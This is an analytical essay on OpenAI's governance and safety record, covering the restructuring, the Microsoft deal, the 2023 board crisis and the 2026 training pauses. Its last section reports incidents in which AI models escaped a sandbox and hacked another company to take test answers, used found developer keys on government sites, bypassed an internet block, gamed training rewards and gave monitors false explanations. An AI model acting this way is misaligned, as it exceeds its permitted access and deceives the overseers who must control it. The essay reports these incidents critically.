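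The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". The board did try to assert itself in November 2023, but the outcome does little to contradict him. Experts and advocates quoted in CalMatters' *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* saw many ways for the company to end up making the decisions. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped organise the opposition, was a little more hopeful. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports that Hedley saw "silver linings" in the rule on safety decisions and in the committee's power to halt releases.

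Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office had secured concessions to ensure that charitable assets served their intended purpose and that safety came first. Taylor called the result the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry and acknowledged that the attorneys general had improved it. The committee's veto is a stronger and more specific safeguard on paper than anything in the 2019 announcement, though the 2019 board also had ample formal authority.

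### Microsoft's new terms and the delayed stock listing

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft changed along with the company's structure. In 2019 OpenAI had offered Microsoft only technology that fell short of AGI. The October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel would have to confirm it. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft lost its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts.

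In April 2026 the two companies loosened their ties further. According to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of its technological progress. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts that share at 20 percent and interprets the new wording as ending the "AGI clause", under which Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity once OpenAI achieved AGI. "An arm of Microsoft" is therefore a less accurate description of OpenAI than it was in 2019, but OpenAI has also abandoned the idea that Microsoft's commercial rights should stop short of AGI.

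Without the cap, OpenAI could also prepare to sell shares to the public, and it filed confidential paperwork with the US securities regulator in June 2026. In September, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026), Altman ruled out a listing that year because "everything happening with safety" made it an ill-advised moment. He said that OpenAI had put up with its "incredibly complicated structure" for moments like this, when it had to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. But OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay in June, when a top consideration was the shaky market debut of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Because the delay suited the mission and the share price equally well, it is weak evidence of which one OpenAI puts first.

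By December, OpenAI expected to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Meanwhile, it was trying to raise up to $20 billion from private investors at a $1.25 trillion valuation. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it had expected.

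## Safety and commercial pressure, from the Anthropic departures to Altman's firing and return

About a year and a half after the Microsoft deal, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several senior colleagues to found Anthropic. Huet plays recordings in which he describes his fears. In one, he remembers looking at GPT-2 and thinking it was crazy that it was possible. In another, he says of a future model trying to destroy humanity, "I think we have basically no ability to stop it."

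Both clips are about the technology, and only a third clip touches on why Amodei left. In it, he says these models have to come from an organisation whose people can believe that its safety principles hold "top to bottom". Huet reads "between the lines" that OpenAI was not much concerned with safety, and adds that the group's exit suggested they didn't trust Altman to do the right thing, though Amodei says neither on her tape.

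Huet says that Amodei and six colleagues left together in 2021. That matches the usual count of seven Anthropic founders, but *The New Yorker*'s 2026 investigation, which Zvi quotes at length, puts their departure in 2020. Anthropic started the following year.

The magazine's account also includes much of what Huet had to infer. OpenAI's Charter promised that if another safety-minded project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands for the Microsoft deal, with this promise at the top, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. He says Altman denied it existed, even though Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

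The veto over mergers made part of the charter's promise depend on an investor's consent. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. That seems too strong, since the veto would not have stopped OpenAI from standing aside for a safer rival. Months later, according to Amodei's notes, Altman accused him and his sister Daniela of plotting a coup, then, in the same conversation, denied having said so. Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior".

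Amodei's account supports Huet's second inference better than her first, though it calls for some caution because he now runs a competitor. He did think OpenAI was giving up a safety commitment, but he concluded in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself".

### Fear as a belief and as a sales pitch

Amodei's fear was common in Silicon Valley, and Huet presents both believers and sceptics. The main believer she features is Qiaochu Yuan, who came to the subject through Harry Potter fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for predicting that superintelligent AI will kill everyone. Yuan dropped out of a mathematics PhD after five years and drifted away from old friends. He decided not to open a retirement account because he expected that by retirement age he would be dead or money would no longer matter. He took jobs at AI safety organisations and would spend hours winning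 over a single sceptic. These choices suggest that his fear was sincere and not just marketing.

Emily Bender, a computational linguist, accepts that such people are sincere but thinks they do harm. She argues that talk of doom draws money and attention away from harms AI already causes, such as exploited workers, stolen data and discriminatory decisions. She says it also advertises AI, because a system that might destroy the world must be very powerful. Neither argument bears on whether the danger is real, since a true warning can also distract people and flatter the companies that issue it.

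Huet then suggests this fear is useful to the industry. In 2019 Altman hired the neuroscientist and author Patrick House to write science fiction for OpenAI for a few months. House doesn't know whether the company ever used his stories, but he tells Huet that giving people "an apocalypse myth" to avert is a tried and true way to motivate them. Yuan agrees from experience that part of the appeal was a "very boyish desire to be a hero".

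The idea that talk of AI doom attracts staff and investors holds up better for staff. According to Zvi, OpenAI attracted its first recruits, including Sutskever, largely by presenting itself as the good guys facing a grave danger. For investors, Huet relies on the idea that a super-powerful AI is exciting, and on a 2015 clip in which Altman, talking about nuclear power, says people overrate dramatic risks and underrate slow, boring ones. She says this "may be why" the industry tells disaster stories. But she also reports that as Altman's profile rose, he stopped saying AI would kill everyone and talked about abundance instead. He made this change just when investors were desperate to put money into AI, which would be odd if talk of doom helped raise money.

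In 2024 Huet told her listeners that AGI was nowhere close. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Brockman had greeted OpenAI's new model, Astra, with "Welcome to the AGI era", and an unreleased OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. An unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude has since helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. However, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that even the companies' internal models don't yet far surpass people in virtually every field.

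### "The board can fire me"

Altman assured the public that the board could fire him. Around the time he became chief executive, he also privately promised Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if they both asked him to. All three confirmed the pact to *The New Yorker*, as Zvi recounts, though Altman denies that he offered it in exchange for the job and Brockman calls it informal. The board found out later and was alarmed that its chief executive had more or less appointed a second board.

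In the autumn of 2023 the official board had six members, so four votes were now enough to remove Altman. The members were Altman himself, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, the entrepreneur Adam D'Angelo and the robotics engineer Tasha McCauley. The board had shrunk from nine because three of Altman's allies had left and had not been replaced, according to Zvi's *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Keach Hagey's reporting for *The Wall Street Journal*.

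That October, Toner co-wrote a research paper that briefly compared OpenAI with Anthropic and judged Anthropic more careful about releasing its products. Altman was upset and, Huet reports, began lobbying directors to remove her. Huet also reports, though OpenAI disputed it, that Altman falsely told one director that another had said Toner should leave. Huet doesn't name the two directors, but Hagey's later account identifies them as Sutskever and McCauley.

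The four directors other than Altman and Brockman planned Altman's firing in secret because they suspected he would outmanoeuvre them if he knew. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a short video call that he was fired. The directors removed Brockman from the board minutes later. They had given Microsoft only a few minutes' warning.

The board was able to fire Altman, just as he had said it could, but it couldn't stop employees from leaving. Microsoft offered a job to any employee who wanted one, and by Monday nearly all of the roughly 800 staff were signing a letter that threatened to accept. OpenAI had also been arranging a sale that would let employees cash in some of their shares, and certain investors hinted that they might pull out unless Altman returned. Refusing to sign therefore meant putting a fortune at risk and defying almost every colleague. Employees were also loyal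 to Altman, but they had shares to worry about only because OpenAI had created a for-profit company in 2019. That company was meant to pay for the nonprofit's mission, but it also gave employees a financial reason to overturn the nonprofit's decision.

Sutskever, the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI, called an all-hands meeting on Sunday that hardly anyone attended. By Monday morning he had signed the letter and said he deeply regretted his part in the firing. On Tuesday night the remaining directors agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on the new board. The old board won some concessions, including an outside investigation, and Altman had to stay off the board until it was over.

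Huet concludes that the directors "tried to exercise their power, and as a result, they were removed", which is true of three of the four. She told Marketplace that the attempt left Altman's power "more cemented than ever". The Scientific American opinion piece *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* blames "a conspiracy of extremely rich people" for stripping the nonprofit of its power, but leaves out the hundreds of employees who signed the letter. Anna Makanju, an OpenAI executive, claimed at Davos that the employees had wanted Altman back and that other forces had not orchestrated his return. Both accounts omit the share sale, which tied the employees' interests to the investors'.

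Altman said at Davos that he considered returning only after directors called him, but this account is disputed. *The New Yorker* reports that on the day of the firing he flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". He says his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day.

Hoffman, who had left the board early that year, blames the directors. He tells Huet that three of the four had never really had experience on other boards, and that a competent board doesn't exclude a member, in this case Brockman, because he might disagree. When Huet points out that a few of them had served on other boards, Hoffman clarifies that he meant boards of fast-growing tech companies. His complaint about Brockman's exclusion is harder to answer. The board might have learned from Brockman's objections how the staff would react, though he would almost certainly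 have warned Altman.

Altman had a point when he replied that the board needed some accountability too, because a nonprofit's directors have no shareholders who can vote them out. In November 2023 employees and investors held them to account instead, though neither group had a duty to put the mission first.

### What the directors knew

OpenAI agreed to have a law firm investigate, but it didn't have to publish the findings and released only a summary. At a short press conference in 2024, it said the board had full confidence in Altman and Brockman. Altman said he wished he had handled a disagreement with a former director with "more grace and care". Toner and McCauley responded that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable.

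A summary like that can't settle whether the directors were right. *The New Yorker* found that the investigators produced no public report and briefed directors orally. Altman said he believed every director who joined after his return had received the briefing, but a person with direct knowledge called that claim "an absolute, outright lie". Zvi, a harsh critic of Altman, takes the magazine's reporting to mean that the inquiry looked only for narrow, possibly criminal wrongdoing. If so, it could have cleared Altman even if he had misled his board.

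According to Hagey's reporting, as Zvi summarises it, the board told the public so little about its reasons because much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and the directors wanted to protect her. They made her interim chief executive without telling her why they had fired Altman, and she soon turned against them. Withholding their reasons was a worse mistake than leaving out Brockman, because the staff letter complained that the board had given no adequate explanation.

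The complaints themselves were fairly specific:

- Altman told the directors that a joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner found that it had approved one.
- Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the required safety approval, and Altman didn't tell the directors. McCauley heard about it from an employee who took her aside after a meeting.
- He told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo could skip the safety board. The head lawyer denied saying so.
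- He didn't tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release, or that he personally owned OpenAI's investment fund. He said the ownership was temporary and for tax reasons.

Sutskever collected about seventy pages of Slack messages, many of them from Murati. According to *The New Yorker*, the complaints were an accumulation of incidents that might each have been dismissed on its own, with no single piece of decisive evidence.

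Zvi argues that the board fired Altman for ordinary misconduct, and that Altman's allies invented the story about a plot by people worried about AI safety. He is right that the complaints are about honesty, but the first three are also about safety reviews, and Sutskever wrote that Altman's behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". The directors could hardly separate honesty from safety, because they relied on the chief executive for information when judging whether a product was safe.

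### Pauses and resignations in 2026

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the team he had led with the researcher Jan Leike fell apart. The team was supposed to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and in 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured so far. Four people who worked on or with the team told *The New Yorker* that it got between 1 and 2 percent. The team's researchers believed the best chips were going to profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. Huet mentions the team's collapse but not the broken promise, which would have been one of the best examples in her series because it included a specific figure.

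In summer 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, during a test. It used stolen credentials and previously unknown security flaws to break into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took the answers to the test. Altman called this OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

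OpenAI's second reason for slowing down, given in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August, was preliminary evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", a threshold for dangerous hacking ability in the company's safety rules. By mid-September Astra was OpenAI's latest public model, so the slowdown can't have delayed its release for long.

A second pause followed in September. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reported that OpenAI had just disclosed several incidents in which its AI agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one, agents found developer keys and used them to gather public Department of Education data. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), which also says experimental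 models had exploited a flaw to get around an internet block.

OpenAI has since written down stricter rules. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it says that structured safety documents should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it calls full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), training now takes place offline, and OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

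A company in a race loses ground when it halts training, so the two pauses are the best evidence that OpenAI will sometimes put safety ahead of speed. But management chose both pauses, so they don't show that the nonprofit could impose one on an unwilling chief executive. Both also came after something had gone wrong.

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned after three and a half years. In an October essay in *The Atlantic*, he wrote that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson says this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures get bigger as the systems get more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns,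 Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wants safety handled as rigorously as it is at a nuclear plant.

OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures, but improving safeguards after each failure is the approach he objects to. The offline training and the safety documents are a better answer because they are meant to prevent failures, but in December 2026 they were too new for anyone to know whether they would work under launch pressure.

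Some of the people building the models share Robinson's doubts. After speaking to more than two dozen sources about OpenAI and Anthropic, Mills reported in November that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. The models have become better at cheating to earn their training rewards, and some hide their reasoning or give the people monitoring them a false explanation. Employees told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

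Amodei left OpenAI to build Anthropic, a company whose safety principles he could fully believe in. Anthropic has a different chief executive, but six years later its employees are having much the same argument as OpenAI's, so Altman's character can explain only part of the commercial pressure.
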